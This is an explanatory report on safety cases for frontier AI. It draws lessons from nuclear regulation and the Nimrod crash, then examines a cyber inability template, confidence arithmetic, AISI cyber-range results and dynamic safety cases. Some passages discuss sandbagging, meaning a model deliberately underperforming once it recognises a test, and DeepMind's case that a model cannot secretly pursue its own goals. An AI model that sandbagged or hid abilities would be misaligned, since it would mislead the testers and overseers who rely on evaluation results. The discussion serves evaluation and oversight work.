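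The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), renames the numerical targets "risk indicators" and the BSO a "regulatory focus level". The new names make clear that inspectors use the lower level to decide where to spend their time, and that it is not a goal for operators. The two figures for accidents with 100 or more deaths stay the same, but some of the lower levels for radiation doses become more lenient. For routine doses to people off the site, the level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. ONR (2026) said it had considered doses around existing sites, modern designs and how accurately such small doses can be measured. It published the old and new values side by side, asked for comments over eight weeks, and promised to revisit the risk framework once it had the panel's findings.

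People may disagree with the looser values, but they can see what changed and why, which they could not do when xAI dropped its specific thresholds.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed only the year before.

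The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined both the aircraft and the organisations behind its safety case. Haddon-Cave later told a nuclear industry audience, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that leaking fuel had caught fire on the exposed cross-feed pipe, which carries hot air from the engines.

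The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the case at £400,000. The aircraft had already been flying for about 30 years, so the case came too late to shape its design, but it could still have revealed design flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades.

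The Nimrod safety case listed the aircraft's hazards, each of which had to be assessed. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and its work contained many errors of fact, analysis and risk classification. The two groups overlapped, so together they made up less than 70% of the hazards. One hazard in both groups was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the cross-feed pipe and a connected duct. The safety case had identified the danger that later destroyed a Nimrod, but nobody had assessed it properly.

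In November 2004, while the work was still going on, the connected duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance lists this among the missed opportunities and says it should have been a "wake up call". A similar incident at a nuclear plant would oblige the operator to review the safety case.

Several things explain why the reviewers accepted the case:

- At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task and that they could sign it off.
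- The Ministry of Defence had contracted out the work and accepted it with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.
- Neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked the questions that would have exposed the gaps.
- Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for so long. Haddon-Cave found that this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

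The misleading meetings only partly excuse the reviewers. A careful reader of the hazard list could have seen how many entries were unfinished. With so many hazards open, the evidence could not establish whether the aircraft was safe or dangerous. The reviewers should have rejected the case and asked for the missing assessments, but in effect they treated a failure to rule out danger as a pass.

Haddon-Cave called this kind of work "paper safety". He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, were to be succinct, "home-grown" and light on documents, among other qualities. The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, but his criticism has lasted. ONR's guide for inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod case. The nuclear industry has the longest experience of safety cases, but it still has to guard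 against paper safety. In June 2026, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* urged nuclear operators to return to practical documents that people use to run a plant, instead of documents written mainly to satisfy the regulator.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Two years after the Nimrod review, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases more generally. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification and regulation, she argued that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted safety analysts to set out instead to find ways the system could cause harm.

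The Nimrod case fits this criticism well. The people who wrote and reviewed it thought they already knew the answer, so they saw a hazard with an unfinished assessment as a gap in the paperwork rather than a possible fire. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar objection to safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases that merely confirm a decision.

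The people who write a safety case may be biased, but a reviewer with no stake in the outcome can look for what they missed. Formal independence is not enough, since the Nimrod case passed even though QinetiQ was its independent adviser. A reviewer also needs time, expertise and the power to reject the case. ONR is in a stronger position than a hired adviser because it grants the licence and can restrict or shut down a plant. An AI company's outside reviewer may depend on the company for access to the model and have no power to stop a release.

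Another remedy is to search for defeaters. Suppose the operator of a nuclear plant claims that at least one of its backup generators will start when needed. The team lists what could make the claim false, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank or a flood in the room where all the generators stand. It then looks for evidence on each possibility and records any doubts it can't resolve. This builds Leveson's goal into the safety case, because the team now has to try to prove the claim wrong.

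A list of doubts is useful only if it affects the decision. The Nimrod's open hazards were such a list, and the case passed anyway. A stricter rule would block approval until somebody resolves any doubt about a serious hazard or changes the design. Finding doubts also takes imagination, so people who had no part in writing the case should do some of this work.

The empirical evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents is limited, as Buhl and colleagues concede, and better evidence would be hard to collect. Industries that use safety cases usually also have licences, inspectors and engineering standards, so it is hard to credit a good safety record to the safety case alone. Major accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison of industries with and without safety cases. For the same reasons, Nimrod can't show that safety cases do more harm than good, though it does show that the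 failure Leveson described can happen even when the safety case identifies the fatal hazard.

### What AI lacks

The pumps, valves and generators in the nuclear example have been in use for decades, so operators can record how often they fail. Analysts can then combine those rates to estimate how likely an accident is, even if it has never happened. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates to combine. A developer can measure how often a safeguard fails in a test, but the result depends on who attacks it and how hard they try.

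Attackers raise a further problem, because nuclear safety cases are mainly about faults and accidents. ONR says that operators would not normally consider theft or sabotage when they choose preventive measures for safety, although they should consider how to limit the consequences. Separate security rules cover deliberate attacks. Many AI safety cases, by contrast, deal mainly with people who want to cause harm. Unlike a faulty generator, an attacker can choose the most damaging moment, look for the weakest safeguard and tell others how to get past it. The probabilities of failure therefore change as attackers respond to the safeguards, and failures that look independent in a test may happen together.

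A nuclear plant also has a largely fixed design. Operators modify it, but they know what they have changed and can work out which parts of the safety case this affects. But further training can change an AI model's behaviour in ways that its developer did not intend and may not notice, and users connect models to new tools after release. The developer therefore can't assume that old test results still hold, even after a change that seems small.

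Nuclear analysts can also describe how a fault would harm people. They know how much radioactive material is on the site, and they can use weather records and population data to calculate how a release would spread and who would be exposed. Estimates of deaths from low doses are still uncertain, but they start from a known quantity of material. By contrast, the harm from an AI model depends on what many people in many places do with it.

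In the nuclear industry, the operator writes the safety case, and an outside body sets the risk limit and judges the result. AI companies usually do all three themselves. They could divide the work as the nuclear industry does without waiting for better data, but somebody would have to give an outside body the authority to set thresholds and judge safety cases.

ONR has a method for dealing with poor data. It distinguishes between a hazard, which is something capable of causing harm, and a risk, which is the chance that the harm occurs. When the hazard is very high or the risk very uncertain, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard. AI developers do much the same when they use capability thresholds. ONR also says that an operator that can't show a radiological hazard is absent should assume one of an appropriate size and justify the choice. Under the same rule, an AI developer that can't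 rule out a dangerous capability would have to plan its safeguards as if the model had it.

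## A cyber safety case based on lack of capability

A developer that can show its model lacks a dangerous ability does not need to plan safeguards against that ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how such an inability argument could work for cyberattacks. The seven researchers worked at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They wrote the template for an imaginary model and accept that some of the template's claims could prove false for a real one. Developers already relied on low scores in cyber tests when they released models. The researchers wanted to write down the reasoning from score to conclusion so that critics could identify exactly which step they doubted.

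The safety case uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which the writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until observable facts can support each of them. The writer can split a claim into parts, such as different kinds of cyberattack, or replace it with a similar claim that is easier to check. For example, "the model is bad at finding software flaws" can be replaced with "the model failed these tests of finding software flaws". Splitting a claim assumes that the parts cover the whole, and replacing this one assumes that the tests resemble the real task. The writer has to state each such assumption as a separate claim and either support it or openly leave it unsupported.

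### From the top claim to a risk model

The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave out a numerical risk threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably for AI. Without one, two reviewers can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody has seen yet. A developer can't test for an attack nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Even this inability argument therefore depends partly on monitoring. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: the harm could happen faster than anyone can respond,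 and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take the model offline at all.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. The template has seven types of attacker, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. Nobody could test every combination, so the developer starts with the easiest ones, in which the AI model needs the least ability to cause serious harm. If the AI model can't help the attacker in these cases, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

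Goemans and colleagues develop the argument for one risk model in detail, down to the evidence. The attacker is a "technical non-expert", for example a data analyst who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks on the attack. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as the water or energy supply. The danger is that the AI model could help this person find and exploit flaws in the infrastructure's software as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

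The defeater at this step is a missing risk model. Governments keep some methods of attack secret for national security, so a developer may not know about the easiest one. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem. The ranking from easy to hard is also based on experience with human attackers, and some attacks ranked as hard may be easier for an AI model than some ranked as easy.

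The template defines uplift as a rise to the level of a more skilled attacker, which leaves two more gaps. It would not count a model that let a non-expert attack a thousand targets instead of ten with no more skill at each. Anterola and colleagues' formula for added harm includes both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the number of attempts, but the template covers only the first. The template also assumes that a person carries out the attack with the model's help, so it leaves out attacks by autonomous AI systems. Goemans and colleagues left both gaps to future research, and in 2024 they still called autonomous attacks speculative.

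### From the risk model to a test result

In the example, the attacker must be able to find a flaw and exploit it. The rest of the argument has to connect these abilities to a test score.

| Step | What the developer claims | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | On two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, the model does not bring a non-expert up to an apprentice's score | The test results described in the last two rows |
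| Adequacy of the tasks | A model that fails the exercises would not help in a real attack either | Experiments with people of known skill, expert opinion |
| Test set-up | The ways of running the test match the ways an attacker could use the model | Expert review of the set-ups |
| Result | The score stayed below the limit, and nobody made a serious error in running or marking the test | Test report, independent review |
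| Elicitation | The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as the attacker could | Records of the methods tried, further training of the model, outside audit |

A proxy task is a concrete task that stands in for a real one. The proxy tasks here are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They are easy to mark because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

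A proxy task may be harder or easier than the real attack. Suppose the exercises involve well-protected software, while many water companies run old software with known flaws. A model could fail every exercise and still help someone attack a water company, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was safe. If the exercises are too easy, a model that would be useless in a real attack may pass them. The inability argument then fails even though the model may be harmless. This is inconvenient for the developer but much less dangerous for everyone else, so it is safer to choose tasks that are too easy. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers, who benefit commercially from tasks on which the model does badly, have the opposite incentive. They recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks, and they warn that scores on separate exercises may not reflect what a model can do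 when it combines its skills.

The limit on the score can also be wrong. To set it, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises using only web search. But volunteers in a study may be less motivated than real attackers. If the apprentices in the study are unusually good, the limit will be too high and a dangerous model may pass.

One way to run the test is a human uplift experiment, in which volunteers attempt the exercises with the model's help. This is close to the risk model but expensive. Another is an automated test, in which the model works through the exercises by itself or with occasional hints. Developers need automated tests as well, because an attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an agent (a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps) and achieve more than by chatting with it.

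Testers may also fail to draw out the model's full ability, which is called under-elicitation. How much effort they need depends on the attacker. If the attacker is a state, they should give the model tools, build software around it, train it further on examples, and keep improving all of these until the gains become small. Even then, others may have better methods that they keep private, and a state may have a secret collection of software flaws to train the model on. The template's remedy is a stricter limit. For example, with invented numbers, if a score of 40% would be dangerous and better methods might add 15 points after release, the developer should treat 25% as the limit.

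Testing a model only a few times can also make it seem less capable than it is. If a model fails an exercise ten times out of ten, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. At a 26% success rate, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the tester would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

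Finally, a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but that judgement can't support a safety case for a newer model. They propose training the model on examples of successful solutions, because they expect that a model could resist such training only if its abilities had suddenly jumped. Developers could look for jumps by comparing successive models. The training can fail if the examples are poor or don't suit the way the model solves problems. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. This seems too relaxed, because the test score would be just as misleading if a model hid an ability from testers and then used it for customers.

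### Combining confidence across claims

The template treats each claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work could assign probabilities. Feakins and colleagues consider assessing confidence a characteristic feature of safety cases in other industries. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of the cyber template.

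Confidence in a safety case is different from the risk it describes. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the reliability of a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict a sunny day, and such predictions may have come true 95% of the time in the past. Similarly, a developer might claim that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 and be 95% confident in the argument for that claim.

This confidence falls quickly when an argument needs several claims to be true at once. Leave novel attacks aside, and suppose that the conclusion depends on four claims:

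- the developer has found the easiest risk models;
- a model that fails the exercises would not help in a real attack;
- the testers drew out the model's full ability;
- the model's score was below the limit.

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each, so that each has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case these chances never overlap: whenever one claim is false, the other three are true. They then add up, and the probability that all four claims are true is

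1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80

If the claims are independent, so that learning about one tells the developer nothing about the others, the probability is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The probability that all four claims are true could be as high as 95% if the same mistake would make them all false. A developer that doesn't know how the claims depend on one another can only rely on 80%. If the four claims imply the conclusion, then the conclusion is also at least 80% likely to be true, and possibly more, because the model might be harmless even if one of the claims is false.

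Barrett and colleagues applied two methods to a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts about each component, and the "product" method multiplies the confidences. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component with either method. They suspect that this would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. With 20 necessary claims at 95% confidence each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the first method guarantees no confidence in the overall claim, and the product method gives 36%.

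A developer can increase its confidence in a claim by supporting it with several different arguments. Suppose one argument rests on automated tests and another on an experiment with human volunteers, and each has an 80% chance of being sound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the developer can be 96% confident in the claim. But if both arguments rely on the same badly chosen exercises, the second adds little confidence.

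The probabilities are mostly judgements. Barrett and colleagues had language models estimate them by playing a panel of experts. Other people can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. However, language models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, and they think much of the benefit comes from trying. A team can deal with the most important doubts first if it estimates how much each one matters, how likely it is to prove correct and how much effort it would take to resolve.

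### How much confidence is enough, and who decides

Barrett and colleagues say that the required confidence should rise with the possible harm. The following calculation, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how much. A company accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year of a disastrous cyberattack. If its inability argument is right, the risk is practically zero, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1 in 100. At 80% confidence, the overall risk is

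0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 1/100 = 1/500 per year

which is 20 times what the company accepts. To stay within the limit, it would need to be at least 99% confident. If the argument depended on four claims of unknown dependence, that would mean 99.75% for each. But if the risk after a mistake were only 1 in 2,000, because few attackers would use the model or most targets are well defended, then 80% would be just enough. The required confidence therefore can't come from the safety case alone. Somebody also has to estimate how bad things would be if the argument were wrong.

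A developer can also be more confident in a claim by making it weaker. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a model poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than a certain percentage. The second claim is easier to support, but a decision-maker who sees only "95% confident" may not notice that the claim itself allows a considerable risk.

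Published standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how rigorous safety work must be for a given level of risk. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so according to Barrett and colleagues, developers have to decide for themselves how much rigor is enough. In practice the decision falls to executives, who may have little technical background. Even if a company can't move the risk threshold, it can pass a model that should fail by accepting a less certain argument that the model is below the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore also set the required confidence before the results are in. Barrett and colleagues recommend common guidelines for assessing confidence, and outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the argument itself.

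### AISI's attack simulations

The strongest models of 2026 have started to pass the tests that an inability argument for cyberattacks needs them to fail. This is a more basic problem than how much confidence the argument can provide. AISI runs some of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to chain many steps together. They therefore cover more of a real attack than separate exercises do.

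One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve tasks at that level before April 2025.

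Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was unable to attack such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A safety case that cited the April failure as evidence of inability would have been out of date for the next version of the model.

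Chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6 completions. Each result comes from ten attempts, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates run from about 7% to 65% and from about 26% to 88%. The difference hardly matters for an inability argument, since a single success is enough to show that the model can do the task. Both results may also understate what the model can do. In April, its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt.

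AISI's narrower tests were becoming too easy as well. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the February trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks. A test can't support an inability argument for models that pass all of it, so the evaluator has to build a harder one.

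AISI did so with a range called Zero Energy, whose network is better protected and has no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The table's exact counts for the Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

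| Results published | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
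| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is a different and harder test than The Last Ones, so comparing the success rates would not measure how much the models improved between May and December.

### Why these results undermine inability claims without measuring risk

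An inability argument has to hold even without safeguards. AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for the test, so its results are directly relevant to such an argument. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. The technical non-expert in the template has several weeks and $1,000, enough for five such runs.

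The results do not prove the template's claim false for these models, because Zero Energy simulates a company rather than a water or power supplier, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But the developer was supposed to show inability by showing that the model failed such tests. Once the model passes them, the developer has to find other evidence or give up the argument. The developer could make a narrower claim, such as that the model can't break into a network without the defenders noticing, but would then need tests against active defenders. In any case, OpenAI has concluded that Astra meets its Critical cyber threshold.

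The part of the template on novel attacks is also weaker now. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. People may disagree about whether these techniques count as novel attacks in the template's sense, but a developer can no longer dismiss the possibility by pointing to past models.

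A cyber range does not measure the other inputs to a risk estimate, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack. It also only partly reproduces a real target's defences. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one of the Windows security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

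Other evidence suggests that defences still matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it did much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

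But the test may also understate the danger. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would also be poor evidence of inability, because this proxy task is harder than many real attacks. A model that can't break into a hardened network may still be able to break into a badly maintained one.

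Some critics thought people were reading too much into such results even before Zero Energy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a reasonable objection to inferring a level of harm from a test score. But it doesn't help a developer argue that its model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, because if GPT-5.5 has similar abilities, that argument is harder to make for both models.

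## Dynamic safety cases and updates across the model lifecycle

Evidence that a model lacks an ability can be out of date within weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's Cooling Tower range showed. Developers that expect this can write a dynamic safety case, which specifies what they will monitor after release and which results will require them to revise its conclusion.

### Why conclusions about thresholds expire

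Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out, AI developers instead keep retraining their models, combining them and giving them new tools. Each of these changes can undermine a safety case, and so can events outside the company:

| What changes | Example | Claim that may become false |
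|---|---|---|
| Tools and prompting methods | Someone writes software that lets the model work on a task for hours | The tests drew out the model's full ability |
| Training | The developer trains the model further on computer code | The tested model is the one in use |
| Access | A model for 50 trusted companies becomes available to everyone | Few attackers can use the model |
| Attacks | A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the safeguards, spreads online | The safeguards stop most harmful requests |
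| Safeguards | Monitoring software stops working in one language | Staff see suspected violations |
| Evidence about harm | Investigators find that attackers need less skill than experts thought | Models below the capability threshold are safe enough |

Better evidence about harm can overturn a safety case's conclusion even if the model, its users and its safeguards stay the same. It can also show that a threshold was too strict, for instance if most targets are better protected than the developer assumed.

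A developer can update its model without notice, so a company that builds a product on it may not know that the model has changed. The company could negotiate a right to advance warning, or regularly run a fixed set of tests to detect changes.

Safety cases can also expire because developers deliberately improve their models' abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert level in testing, the models it develops before the next regular tests will also stay below the capability threshold. The reviewers object that some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, such as situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own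 circumstances), also make a product more useful, so the company is actively trying to improve them. The reviewers want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

### The safety case before and after release

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers begin the safety case while they are designing the system. At this stage, developers sketch the argument they hope to make and use it to choose safeguards that belong in the model. If they plan to argue that the model knows little about making pathogens, for example, they have to filter the data before training starts. The sketch also helps them find missing evidence, and they keep records that the finished case may need.

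Before release, the developer completes the safety case for one version of the model in one setting. A reviewer examines it, and it goes to the people who decide on the release. The scope should list which later changes the case already covers and which require an update, such as opening the model to more users.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets such a limit by including margins for a year of better prompting and software and for further training. It describes this training as using "over 10%" of the computing power spent on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The imaginary model used 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so 10% would be 10<sup>25</sup>.

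"Over 10%" sets no maximum, so a real safety case would need an exact figure to show when the margin had run out. Computing power is also a rough measure of how much a model has changed, because a short round of training on well-chosen examples can weaken its refusals. The one-year margin depends on a forecast, and would last only four months if a new tool brought a year's worth of progress in that time.

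After release, the developer checks the safety case's assumptions against what happens. If the case relies on an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual rate. Buhl and colleagues suggest updating the case on regular dates and after events such as a new jailbreak or a large gain in capability from new tools. Using both is safest, since a yearly review may come months after a jailbreak, and gradual changes may never trigger an event-based update. European and Californian rules add legal deadlines.

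Google DeepMind's framework relied mainly on scheduled updates when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed it in 2025. The company promised to update its risk domains and capability thresholds at least once a year. But it did not describe how it would revise its risk models in response to a new risk found after release, and it scored 10% on this criterion.

### Safety performance indicators

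Makers of self-driving cars have a more systematic way to notice that a safety case is out of date. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind the method and looks for its weak points.

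An AI developer might claim that its safeguards stop at least 95% of harmful requests. Each month, auditors check a sample of requests, and the indicator fails if the safeguards stopped fewer than 95% of the harmful ones. A passing result does not prove the claim, because the auditors may not recognise the most skilful attacks as harmful.

Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as crashes or successful attacks, while leading indicators give a warning beforehand. As leading indicators, a car maker might count how often an emergency system switches on unexpectedly, and an AI developer might measure how well its model does on hacking exercises with the newest tools. UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

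Lagging indicators are almost useless for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, but the true risk is 1 in 100. The company still has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a disaster, so a year without one is very weak evidence that the risk is below the threshold.

Ratiu and colleagues doubt that any set of indicators can cover a complex system completely. A large safety case contains too many claims to attach an indicator to each, and a warning may come too late. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One of these raises an alarm if a loss occurs even though no indicator lower in the safety case had failed, so the manufacturer knows it needs better warnings.

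Most monitors report only whether something has violated a limit. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with machine learning in safety-relevant systems, notes that they usually don't say how confident anyone should be about the probability of failure. The following calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a developer could work this out. It considers just two possibilities: either a safeguard fails in 1% of attacks, or it fails in 5%. At first the developer is 90% confident in the lower figure. Testers then make 100 independent attacks, and 3 succeed. The probability of exactly 3 successes is 6.1% if the failure rate is 1%, and 14.0% if it is 5%. By Bayes' rule, the developer's confidence in the lower figure should fall to

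(0.9 × 0.061) / (0.9 × 0.061 + 0.1 × 0.140) ≈ 0.80

If none of the attacks had succeeded, its confidence would have risen above 99%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) also uses monitoring data to raise or lower confidence in individual claims, but with different mathematics.

Such a number is reliable only if the sample is representative. If a safeguard fails in 1% of attacks overall but in 40% of attacks in one language, attackers will soon use that language. *CUBICS* raises a similar problem with monitors in general, which usually don't account for how often each situation occurs.

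### From a failed indicator to the affected claims

When an indicator fails, the developer has to find out what else depends on the claim. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case requires many others. Engineers find these further changes hard to trace if the case is a long document without a clear structure.

A safety case is easier to update if it is stored as linked claims and evidence. For each test result, the developer could record the model version, the date, the tools used and the claims that depend on it. A program can then check whether the result belongs to the current model and is within its limit. If either check fails, the program marks every claim that depends on the result for review. People still have to judge whether a hacking exercise resembles a real attack, because no program can decide that.

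Engineers have developed several versions of this idea:

- *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety-critical systems, has engineers choose which parts of the case a computer should check while the system is running. The checker reports whether the case still holds but must not take control of the system.
- Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use measurements from operation to revise the risk assessment of an aircraft that taxis by itself. They also outline a formal test of whether the indicators and the safety case are consistent with each other.
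- For frontier AI, Lee and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for a "Dynamic Safety Case Management System", which links claims to current measurements and partly automates revisions. Its designers demonstrated it on a template for a cyber safety case. A template can show how the links would work, but only use on a real model could show whether a company would notice a dangerous change in time.

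Somebody also has to act on the result. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues want the operations, safety and development teams to have clear responsibilities and to look for the cause of every failed indicator. Depending on how much the risk has risen, the manufacturer may reduce the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road. It may also have to change the software, the safety case or the indicators. An AI developer could similarly limit a model's tools, restrict access or withdraw the model, but not once it has published the weights.

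### One change from indicator to verdict

The following example continues the cyber case from the previous section, and all its numbers are invented. A developer has released a model on the grounds that it is not capable enough to help a non-expert carry out a serious attack. As before, the capability threshold is 40% on a set of hacking exercises, and the model may score no more than 25% at release. The 15-point margin allows for a year of improvements in tools. The model solved 36 of 200 exercises, or 18%.

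Every month the developer repeats the test with the best tools available. The indicator fails if the score is more than 15 points higher than at release. In the fourth month, someone publishes an agent tool that lets the model run scanning software and keep notes over many hours. With this tool the model solves 78 exercises, or 39%, which is 21 points more than at release.

The team looks for mistakes, such as marking errors or solutions that have leaked online, and finds none, so it concludes that its forecast was wrong. The score is still just below 40%, but with only 200 exercises, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 46%. The developer therefore can't rule out that the model has crossed the capability threshold.

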